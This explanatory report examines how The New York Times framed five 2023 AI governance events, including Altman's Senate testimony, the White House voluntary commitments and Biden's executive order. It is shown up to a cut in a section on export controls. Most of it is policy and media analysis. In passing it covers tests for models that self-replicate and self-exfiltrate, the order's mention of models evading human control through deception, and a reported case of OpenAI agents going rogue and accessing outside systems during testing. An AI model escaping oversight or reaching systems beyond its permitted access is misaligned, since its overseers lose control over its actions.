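# How The New York Times Covered AI Governance in 2023

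## The five events and the arguments about risk

AI governance is the set of laws, official orders and company promises that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. It was largely a specialist subject until November 30, 2022, when the San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. During 2023 the US Senate, the White House, the British government and the European Union each took it up in public, and The New York Times reported on five of their attempts:

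- May 16: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee and proposed that the government license powerful AI models. A hearing binds nobody.
- July 21: Seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, meaning public promises that no regulator can enforce.
- October 30: President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It bound federal agencies and required some developers to report to the government, until President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.
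- November 1 and 2: Governments and companies met at Bletchley Park in England, where the governments issued the Bletchley Declaration, a statement of shared concern that bound none of them.
- December 8: EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act. The deal was provisional, but the law that followed binds companies that offer AI in the EU.

The people at these events disagreed about what the danger was, so a reporter covering them had to decide which danger to put first. That decision is part of framing, the choice of which aspects of an event a news report puts first. The following account of the Times's framing is based on headlines, published summary lines, outside accounts and the primary documents of each event, not on a reading of the full articles.

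### Extinction risk, catastrophic misuse and present harms

Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Those who argue that this risk is real expect developers to keep making systems more capable. It may be hard to ensure that a very capable system acts in people's interests, and one that does not could escape their control and keep them from regaining it, even if nobody intended harm. In 2023 the case rested mostly on reasoning about systems that did not exist yet, along with expert opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine learning researchers whose median respondent saw a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. Sceptics dispute the step from greater capability to loss of control. There is no obvious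 path from models that predict the next word to a machine with hostile intent, according to an essay in Undark, a science magazine.

Catastrophic misuse is the use of AI to cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It can happen even when the AI does exactly what its user wants. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, told The New York Times that it was hard to see how anyone could stop bad actors from using the technology. The Los Angeles Times repeated his remark in *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023).

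Present harms are the damage AI already does or could soon do, such as discrimination, disinformation, privacy loss and job loss. The evidence for them is different because it includes actual cases, and journalists uncovered many of these. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) mentions the child benefit scandal in the Netherlands and COMPAS, an American algorithm for predicting whether offenders will commit further crimes.

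The categories of risk overlap. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk, sorts the dangers of AI into eight categories, and its examples include AI-designed chemical weapons and personalized disinformation as well as AI that humans can no longer control. Experts also disagree on how to rank the risks. In the survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts picked the three areas that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by the centralization of power (23.5 percent) and disinformation (22.1 percent). So a reporter could find a qualified person to support leading a story with almost any risk.

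### The extinction statement of May 30, 2023

Two weeks after Altman's testimony, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who ran three of the leading AI companies. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both hold the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, also signed, but no leader from Meta did.

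The comparison with nuclear war concerned the effort needed as well as the danger. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in the release that countries had cooperated to reduce nuclear risks and that future AI systems called for as much effort. One of his examples of how things might go wrong was catastrophic misuse in the form of bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics, as Bova reported in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*. The discussion of extinction was therefore not limited to machines that escape control.

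The organizers deliberately kept the May 30 statement to one sentence. In a preamble that DW quoted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct text might help. The brevity probably also broadened the list of signatories. A March letter signed by Elon Musk and others had called for a six-month pause in AI development, and executives of the major AI companies had not signed it. The May 30 statement didn't call for a pause or propose any rules, so a chief executive could sign it without changing anything at work.

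The essay in Undark argued that pointing to a hypothetical threat costs AI companies far less than dealing with the harms and costs they already cause. Brian Merchant, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, had written in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" was good marketing for someone in Altman's position, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz called the center's funding opaque and wondered whether the campaign was connected to executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times added that Facebook and other social media companies had earlier asked for regulation and were then included when lawmakers wrote it.

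The marketing charge fits the companies better than the professors, many of whom had no product to sell. Later events gave it some support. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, points out that within fifteen months Altman went from calling regulation "essential" before Congress to lobbying against what the institute considers a minor safety provision. That is a reason to doubt how much Altman wanted regulation. Whether the danger is real is a separate question, and would be even if every executive on the list had signed for commercial reasons.

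### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The charge of distraction is more serious, because it can be true even if everyone is sincere. In June 2023 the editors of the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI was posing risks today. They called such narratives unconstructive fearmongering. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how the public weighs risks, tries to answer this criticism. The AI Now Institute makes the same complaint about lawmaking. It argues that worries about extinction became the main focus in 2023 and often drew attention away from new policy on material harms and from enforcing existing laws.

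The signatories had already answered this briefly in their press release. They called it crucial to address the harms that people around the world were already feeling, and asked for foresight about later systems as well. But the widely quoted sentence did not mention those existing harms.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) answers the charge at greater length by separating it into two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has certain effects, such as more hype and investment or a bigger public role for technology executives. The second is that these effects draw attention away from present harms. The paper questions both. Investment in generative AI did rise, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and it may also explain the rise in extinction worries. More investment does not necessarily reduce concern for present harms, which companies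 have to worry about anyway because they damage the brand. The paper concedes that talk of extinction could distract if it is very abstract, deals only with systems that do not exist, and explicitly downplays current harms. The May 30 sentence was abstract and mostly about the future, but it did not downplay current harms, although it did not mention them.

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this dispute in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of The New York Times, so that only the content would differ between groups. One group saw five items about existential threats, another saw five about immediate harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. Everyone then rated how capable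 AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how large their impact would be.

The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 in the February experiment and by 0.25 in June. Concern about immediate harms mostly held steady or rose a little, and in the June data participants rated those harms as more likely than existential ones regardless of which headlines they had seen. The exception was in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested (adjusted p = 0.051), and it did not reappear in the larger June experiment, where the estimate was slightly positive.

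This is decent evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that a reader who worries about extinction stops worrying about bias or jobs. It is much weaker evidence about governments, because a survey respondent can rate every danger highly, while legislatures and regulators have limited time and staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against the distraction of individuals, but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

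The AI Now Institute gives examples that bear on that open question, but no comparison. It notes that most government work on AI safety after 2023 was voluntary and led by industry. That is consistent with distraction, but industry might have won the same position without any talk of extinction. The institute also counts Biden's executive order among the "bright spots" of the period because it gave officials ways to hold the government accountable for its own use of AI. Biden signed the order two days before the Bletchley summit opened, so at least in Washington, concern about extinction had not displaced every other concern about AI.

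### What studies of the coverage measured

Article counts mostly do not show extinction crowding out other subjects in the news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted the risks that news media in 27 countries reported into six categories. Societal risks came first and existential risks fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. Allaham and colleagues collected 31,252 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to identify and classify the negative impacts. Socioeconomic and environmental risks led overall. Among American outlets, those on the right gave the most space to malicious use, while those on the left gave the most to socioeconomic and environmental risks.

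We can learn little about the Times from either count. Allaham and colleagues compared countries and political leanings, not individual newspapers. They used Times articles to find most of their search terms, but they could not collect articles behind paywalls, so their sample probably includes few articles from the Times. Counts like these also give a front-page story and a short inside item equal weight, so they miss much of how a newspaper frames a subject.

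*An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) comes closer. It scores 1,682 headlines about AI from ten European and American newspapers, published from June 2022 to May 2023, for "AI anxiety". The score combines nine features, including questions, the future tense, AI as the subject of the sentence, and mentions of dangers such as an uprising of machines. The Times ran 10.69 times as many AI headlines in the six months after ChatGPT's release as in the six months before. Its anxiety score was among the three highest over the whole year, but fell after the release, as it did at every national paper in the sample except Spain's El País. This seems to conflict with *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), which found that coverage in general became more cautious and even alarmist. However, the two papers measured different things, and the anxiety score is rough,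 since a question mark can raise it. The score also doesn't separate extinction from other dangers, and the sample ends on May 31, so it covers only one of the five events, Altman's testimony.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit followed the Times for longer, from June 2020 to September 2023, alongside a Dutch and a Brazilian newspaper. All three newspapers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate impacts, according to *Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester summary of the study. Magalhães and Smit found that the coverage presented AI as unavoidable, with its course still uncertain, but they did not find systematic hype. Magalhães argues that this portrayal served the large technology companies because it left little room for people who wanted to resist the technology altogether.

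Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined the Times alone and reported that 67 percent of the people it quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Of the people it mentioned, 3.5 percent came from civil society groups. The articles she studied date from January to March 2024, just after the five events, so her figures are only indirect evidence of the newspaper's habits in 2023. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, examined the Times together with The Wall Street Journal and found that societal and economic impacts came up most often.

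None of these studies isolates what the Times published about the five events or counts how often the Times put extinction ahead of misuse or present harms.

### The Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft

The Times was also in a dispute with two of the companies it covered, Microsoft and OpenAI. The New York Times' *Complaint* (2023), dated December 27, 2023, less than three weeks after the EU deal, accuses both companies of infringing the newspaper's copyright by using its articles to build their AI products. In a passage of the complaint that Legal Dive quotes, the Times said it had approached both companies in April 2023 to raise its concerns and explore an amicable resolution, without success. By its own account, then, the Times had an unsettled claim against OpenAI before Altman testified and throughout the rest of the year.

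The grievance is about a present harm, so the company had a reason to welcome attention to such harms and strict rules for AI developers. None of the studies above tests whether this interest affected the newsroom's coverage. Other publishers had the opposite interest. The German media company Axel Springer signed a three-year deal with OpenAI that same December, as Fortune (2023) reported, and Axios, an American news site that has followed the case, discloses a licensing agreement with OpenAI.

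The case is still open. On September 4, 2026, both sides asked the federal court in New York for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The Times argues that the companies copied its work on a large scale to build commercial substitutes for it, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). OpenAI replies that copyright law permits training on publicly available works and does not protect reported facts. The Justice Department had filed a brief supporting OpenAI on September 3. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the Times and the other publishers suing OpenAI, who together assert rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a decision in early November. If Judge Sidney Stein does not resolve the case by summary judgment, a trial could follow in 2027.

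## Sam Altman's Senate testimony, May 2023

Altman first testified to Congress on May 16, 2023, before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, called the session the first in a series intended to write the rules of AI. The other two witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticizing the kind of AI that OpenAI builds. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), covers almost three hours.

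Blumenthal opened the hearing with a recording of what sounded like his own voice, warning about disinformation and biased algorithms. Software had cloned the voice from his floor speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. He asked what would have happened if the recording had been an endorsement of Ukraine's surrender or Vladimir Putin's leadership.

Several senators said that Congress had acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake. Josh Wallin, a fellow at the think tank CNAS (2023), drew the same lesson the next day. This regret helps explain why the senators were so pleased with a chief executive who asked for rules. Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

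### The licensing proposal

In his opening statement Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities. The details came later, when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific rules. Altman proposed three:

1. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the license away.
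2. The government would set safety standards in the form of tests that a model must pass before release. One test would check whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.
3. Independent experts would audit whether a model meets the standards, so that the public would not have to rely on the company or the agency alone.

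Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Altman to define the threshold above which the rule would apply. Altman said the easiest option was to set it by the amount of computation used in training. That threshold would have to change over time, for example by falling as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model can do, which is harder to write into law but more accurate. When Ossoff pressed for examples, Altman named the ability to influence a person's behavior or beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents.

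The first of these examples fits badly with the rest of the plan. Marcus had already told the senators about research showing that opinionated language models changed their users' views, so a rule based on influence might cover chatbots that were already on the market. Yet Altman told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that licensing was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of the mental work people do, and not for what current models could do. He was improvising at Ossoff's request and had offered to send a more considered answer later, but the exchange shows that Congress would have to do much of the work of defining a "threshold of capabilities."

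Altman wanted stricter rules for OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and lighter ones for startups, researchers and open-source developers. He also wanted international standards and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. He argued that the United States could push other countries toward such standards because of its power over the leading companies and the supply of chips.

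Marcus went further in some respects, asking for a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration conducts for medicines, and for an agency that could recall products afterwards. Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Hirono doubted that this would work for general-purpose tools, since the same system can write a joke or help with election fraud. Montgomery told Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, that she did not think a new agency was needed. But when Cory Booker of New Jersey later asked whether she could imagine the need for a specialized one, she replied, "Oh, absolutely."

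Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, distrusted agencies because he thought the industries they regulate usually capture them. He preferred to let people who had been harmed sue the companies. Marcus answered that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that it was often unclear which laws applied. Blumenthal, a former prosecutor, said Congress could create ten agencies and the companies would still outmaneuver them if they lacked money and scientists.

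### The dangers that came up

Most of the hearing dealt with present harms, and elections came up repeatedly. Altman called the ability of models to manipulate people and supply interactive disinformation "one of my areas of greatest concern", with a presidential election due the next year. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota described a test in which ChatGPT, drafting a tweet about a crowded polling place, directed voters to a made-up address. She also wanted AI companies to pay news organizations for their content, and Altman replied that he hoped OpenAI's tools would help the news business. The Times later said it had raised a similar grievance with OpenAI a month before the hearing.

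Altman expected GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to automate some jobs entirely and to create better ones. Marcus was less confident that past experience would be a reliable guide. He thought artificial general intelligence would eventually replace a large share of human work, perhaps in 50 years.

Catastrophic misuse got much less time. Altman gave the example of biological agents, and Marcus was concerned that AI systems that could act on the internet might create cybersecurity risks or order chemicals. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might "intentionally or unintentionally" use the technology to "kill all of us". Doing so intentionally would be catastrophic misuse, while doing so unintentionally is closer to an extinction risk from AI that nobody can control.

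The clearest reference to extinction came when Blumenthal read aloud Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and asked about his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. Marcus pointed out that job losses were surely not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had not told the senators what his worst fear was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways.

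That answer could refer to any of the three kinds of risk. His proposal to test whether models could copy themselves and escape suggested more specifically that he was thinking about loss of control, but no senator followed up. Near the end, Marcus said "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman said the focus on current risks was appropriate, but asked for time to discuss more capable systems too. Two weeks later he signed the extinction statement, which was far more explicit than anything he had volunteered at the hearing.

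### How the news reports framed the hearing

The Times headline was "OpenAI's Sam Altman Urges A.I. Regulation in Senate Hearing". It emphasized Altman's call for regulation and mentioned no dangers. The headline alone does not show which risks the article discussed or how much space it gave to critics.

CNN also opened with the call for regulation, reporting that Altman "urged lawmakers to regulate artificial intelligence". It then covered election manipulation, the licensing idea and jobs. The Associated Press story, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems* (O'Brien, 2023), began with the call for government intervention too. Its background paragraphs mentioned cheating on homework, falsehoods, copyright and jobs. It did not include the licensing plan because this early version was written as the hearing began.

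Axios' *Altman enjoys Hill honeymoon phase* (2023), a newsletter for people who follow policy closely, had a different focus. It began by contrasting Altman's warm reception with the grilling that technology executives usually get, then went through six policy themes and added a "reality check" to each. Under data privacy, for instance, it observed that AI companies said they wanted smart regulation while "all moving as fast as they can". It also reported that OpenAI and IBM disagreed over licensing, which readers would miss if they saw only the request for regulation.

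None of these three reports mentioned extinction. CNN came closest when it quoted the March letter calling for a pause, which warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), a press release from Senator Hawley's office, likewise focused its headline on election integrity and company liability. The omission fairly reflected the hearing, where senators mostly discussed present harms. The decision to lead with Altman's request was more consequential, because it made a company's chief executive the main advocate of regulation in the story.

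### The criticism that industry set the terms

Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute and a former adviser at the Federal Trade Commission, saw the "chummy" hearing as a sign of how well private events like Altman's dinner with lawmakers had worked. She also called the idea that AI is too difficult for Congress to understand "a convenient narrative" that moves accountability from elected representatives to the industry that benefits.

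The dinner alone is weak evidence, because CNN reported that the more than 60 guests were members of the House, and senators held the hearing. But the transcript supports West's broader point. Blumenthal and Booker both cited private conversations with Altman in praising him. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the new rules. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. A company that helps define the threshold, write the tests and suggest the regulators has a great deal of influence over its own supervision.

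Some also suspected a commercial motive. In *AI's Marketing Push Gets An Assist from Congress*, Harris repeated the marketing charge and added that slowing everyone down hurts the companies at the back more than the one in front. Marcus told the senators that rules could be so burdensome that only big companies could comply, while achieving little else. Altman had just raised the same concern about smaller companies, and his plan was meant to spare them, but a license for the most powerful models could still protect the current leaders from startups trying to catch up.

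Altman may have been sincere, which Harris offered as the least cynical explanation. Marcus, who was no ally of OpenAI, told the senators that Altman's sincerity was "very apparent physically" from the next chair. Blumenthal said that many industries claim to favor rules and then object to every actual rule, but he sensed that this time the willingness was genuine. Sincerity would not answer West's complaint about who decides, though, because even an honest executive can have too much say.

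The industry was also divided, and IBM opposed the central part of Altman's plan. Even if OpenAI set the terms of the discussion in May 2023, Congress did not create the agency it had asked for.

### From licensing to "disastrous" to mandatory rules

Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, for a Commerce Committee hearing on competition with China. By then Donald Trump was president, and the discussion had shifted from restraining AI to building it faster. According to a machine-made transcript by Coconote, a senator asked how harmful it would be if America copied the EU with a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. Altman said it would be "disastrous". GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* called this a striking reversal, because two years earlier his first recommendation had been to create an agency to license the technology.

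The senator's question was loaded, and Altman's answer did not reject all regulation. Tech Policy Press summarized him as opposing any requirement that developers vet their systems before release, which is broader than the senator's question. Altman also said he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". But even a light license is a form of prior approval, so the two testimonies conflict on the main point.

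Altman had also become less enthusiastic about official standards. Senator Maria Cantwell asked the witnesses whether the country needed standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The other three witnesses, from AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft, said yes. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025) records Altman's answer as "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

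Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*, observed that safety was largely absent from Altman's 2025 testimony, whereas in 2023 he had mentioned it dozens of times. She added that half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by the summer of 2024. thezvi's simpler guess, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, is that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. Altman had already told senators in 2023 that regulation might slow American companies and let China move ahead, but he gave that worry much more weight in 2025.

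During 2026 OpenAI moved back toward binding rules, but not toward licensing. In June it published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposed a federal framework based on state safety laws and a stronger role for CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* that Altman urged lawmakers that same week to fund government testing and reject pre-release approvals. So his objection to prior approval was more than a reply to one leading question. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that the blueprint's main requirements, including third-party audits and evaluations of severe risks, depend on prerequisites it does not state.

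OpenAI's tone became more urgent after some of its AI agents went rogue and accessed outside systems during testing, Shah reported for Reuters in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. On September 9, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that AI which speeds up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress for mandatory rules based on capability, including common tests, independent assessment and incident reporting. The rules would apply only to the few laboratories building the most capable systems.

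Much of this resembles the 2023 plan, including the capability threshold, the tests, the outside experts and the lighter treatment of small developers. But it doesn't include the license or any government power to approve a model before release. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the requests to Congress, but Lehane's post mentions such a gate only as OpenAI's internal practice for its Astra model. The government reviewed Astra before the end of that summer. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman said the process was voluntary but "we of course did it."

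When OpenAI asked California in August to add requirements to its AI safety law, Fortune (2026) revived the suspicion that such rules might protect the company from competitors. Altman has also returned to the international part of his 2023 proposal. He and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a global body that could slow the development of the most advanced AI if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. On September 15, Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026) reported that Altman had promised OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, but had insisted that pacing was different from stopping.

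## The White House commitments and executive order, July and October 2023

Two months after Altman asked senators for a licensing agency, the industry gave the White House something much milder. On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments. The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), lists them in this order:

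1. Test models by red-teaming, in which staff and outside experts attack a model to find its flaws.
2. Work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, among companies and with governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that contain what a model has learned, from hackers and disloyal insiders.
4. Give outsiders an incentive, such as a bounty, to report weaknesses.
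5. Develop watermarks or other ways for people to recognize AI-generated audio and images.
6. Publish reports on what new models can do, where they fail and how they might affect society.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The red-teaming commitment covered all three kinds of risk. Testers were to check whether models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, whether they showed bias or discriminated, and whether they could copy themselves, which Altman had also wanted to test for in May.

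Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the item on self-replication. In Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments*, she said it "doesn't sound like grounded thinking about actual risks" and suspected that it came from hype about artificial general intelligence. But testing for self-replication is one way to find out whether she is right, and it didn't replace the tests for bias.

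### Which models the commitments covered

The commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House named GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 among the models at this frontier, so these commitments did not cover the chatbots people were using that summer. Tim Fist, a fellow at the think tank CNAS, pointed out in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that a new model no better than GPT-4 would also be exempt, as would specialized systems. He still considered the announcement meaningful, because the seven companies included most of those able to build a frontier model.

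When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the commitments to cover any model more powerful than the signing company's own best one. Under the July wording, a company that stayed behind the leaders could have signed without ever releasing a model the commitments covered.

The commitments had other gaps. The watermarking promise didn't cover written text, the main output of the most powerful systems of the time. The companies also agreed to release model weights only when they intended to and had considered the security risks. Paul Scharre of CNAS called this "a gaping hole", because anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards. Meta, one of the seven companies, had released the weights of its Llama 2 model that week, and an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day.

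### Why nothing enforced them

The commitments were voluntary, carried no penalties, and were hard to check. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards*, an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that the companies did not agree on a common set of tests or on how often and in how much detail they would report. The Associated Press reported in Fortune (2023) that some commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would do the auditing. The privacy group EPIC made a similar complaint in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) and asked Congress and regulators for enforceable rules.

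The administration called the commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues took effect. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, said the administration would ask Congress for the authority to hold companies accountable.

### Government pressure or existing practice

The Times headline, "Pressured by Biden, A.I. Companies Agree to Guardrails on New Tools", presents the commitments as a concession the president extracted. The Associated Press wrote that the administration had "brokered" them, which sounds more like a negotiation.

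Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris had applied some pressure in May, when they called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress their responsibility for safe products. That pressure may explain why the companies signed, but it does not show that they gave up much. WilmerHale observed that many AI companies already did red-teaming. Fist noted that they had a financial reason to guard their weights, since training a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars. Bender thought the vague wording might reflect what the companies were willing to accept. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, said they wanted to help write "the test by which they will be graded", much the same complaint that critics had made about Altman's hearing.

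The headline therefore describes the politics fairly but overstates the result. "Guardrails" suggests something that restrains a company even if it changes its mind, and these promises couldn't do that.

### Whether the companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looks for evidence of each in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The companies were the original seven, the eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

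The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Inflection scored 37. The seven original signers averaged 69 percent, the September group averaged 45, and Apple scored 13.

Scores also varied a lot between commitments. Watermarking had the highest average, 92 percent, but companies that did not make audio or images got the points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84 percent. Red-teaming averaged 35 percent, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had public evidence of tests in every risk area on the White House's list. The security of model weights had the lowest average, which is 17 percent in the paper's summary and 23 percent in its detailed results. The figures differ because Palantir has full marks in the detailed results and zero in the summary.

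A low score means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove that a company broke its word. The companies had promised to publish reports only under the sixth commitment, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. But the scoring was sometimes lenient. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

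The study can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments, but some of its results fit the critics' view. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, something the market rewards anyway. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the original signers scored higher because the promises better matched their existing business practices. They write that their findings largely agree with earlier assessments by Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review and Kevin Roose of the Times. Roose published his in 2023, so at least one Times writer examined the commitments closely that year.

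### What the executive order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30. At nearly 20,000 words it was far broader than the commitments, and most of it told federal agencies what to do. Its full text is in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Four of its main provisions sort by risk as follows:

| Provision | Kind of risk | Who had to do what |
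|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Catastrophic misuse and extinction risk | Developers of the most powerful models had to report their training plans, security measures and test results to the government. |
| Weapons | Catastrophic misuse | Agencies had to study how AI might help people make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to tighten the screening of DNA orders. |
| Discrimination | Present harms | Agencies had to coordinate the enforcement of civil rights law and issue guidance on hiring, housing and public benefits. |
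| Watermarking | Present harms | The Commerce Department had to study ways of labeling AI-generated content and write guidance on them. |

The reporting duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", which were large, broadly useful models that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order's examples were models that could make it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Arguments about extinction risk depend on that last possibility, which the order included in a binding federal document.

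Developers of these models had to tell the government about their training runs, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected. They also had to share red-teaming results, which, until the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote its testing guidance, had to include any tests the company had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The order therefore made part of the July commitments mandatory, although it required companies to describe their precautions, not to adopt particular ones.

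Biden based this duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that presidents have used mostly in wartime. The law also helped increase supplies of N95 masks early in the COVID pandemic, according to Scientific American's *Biden's Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start, Experts Say*. Using existing powers let Biden impose the duty without a new vote in Congress, but the next president can undo an executive order by issuing another.

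The weapons provisions relied partly on research funding. Agencies that funded life-science research were to require their grantees to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that followed a new screening framework. The aim was to stop people from ordering the material to make a dangerous design they had got from an AI model.

The order relied largely on existing laws to address discrimination. It directed the attorney general to report on AI in sentencing, parole and predictive policing, the Labor Department to write hiring guidance for federal contractors, and the housing department to explain how automated tenant screening could violate fair housing law. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told Scientific American that she wanted stronger enforcement requirements against biased algorithms.

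The watermarking provisions did not require any private company to label anything. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford University, doubted that what policymakers expected was technically possible, since no robust method for labeling AI content existed.

The order's new requirements for AI developers therefore concerned catastrophic misuse and loss of control, while it dealt with present harms mainly through guidance and existing law. People who think talk of extinction distracts from present harms could cite this as support for their view. But discrimination was already illegal, whereas no federal rule had required developers to report on dangerous capabilities. The order also spent far more text on workers, patients, privacy, civil rights and the government's own use of AI than on models that escape control.

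### The export controls that did not appear

In July, CNAS noted that the Times expected the coming order to focus on new export controls for AI. Fist suggested that these might include limits on the distribution of frontier models and tighter rules on advanced chips and cloud computing.

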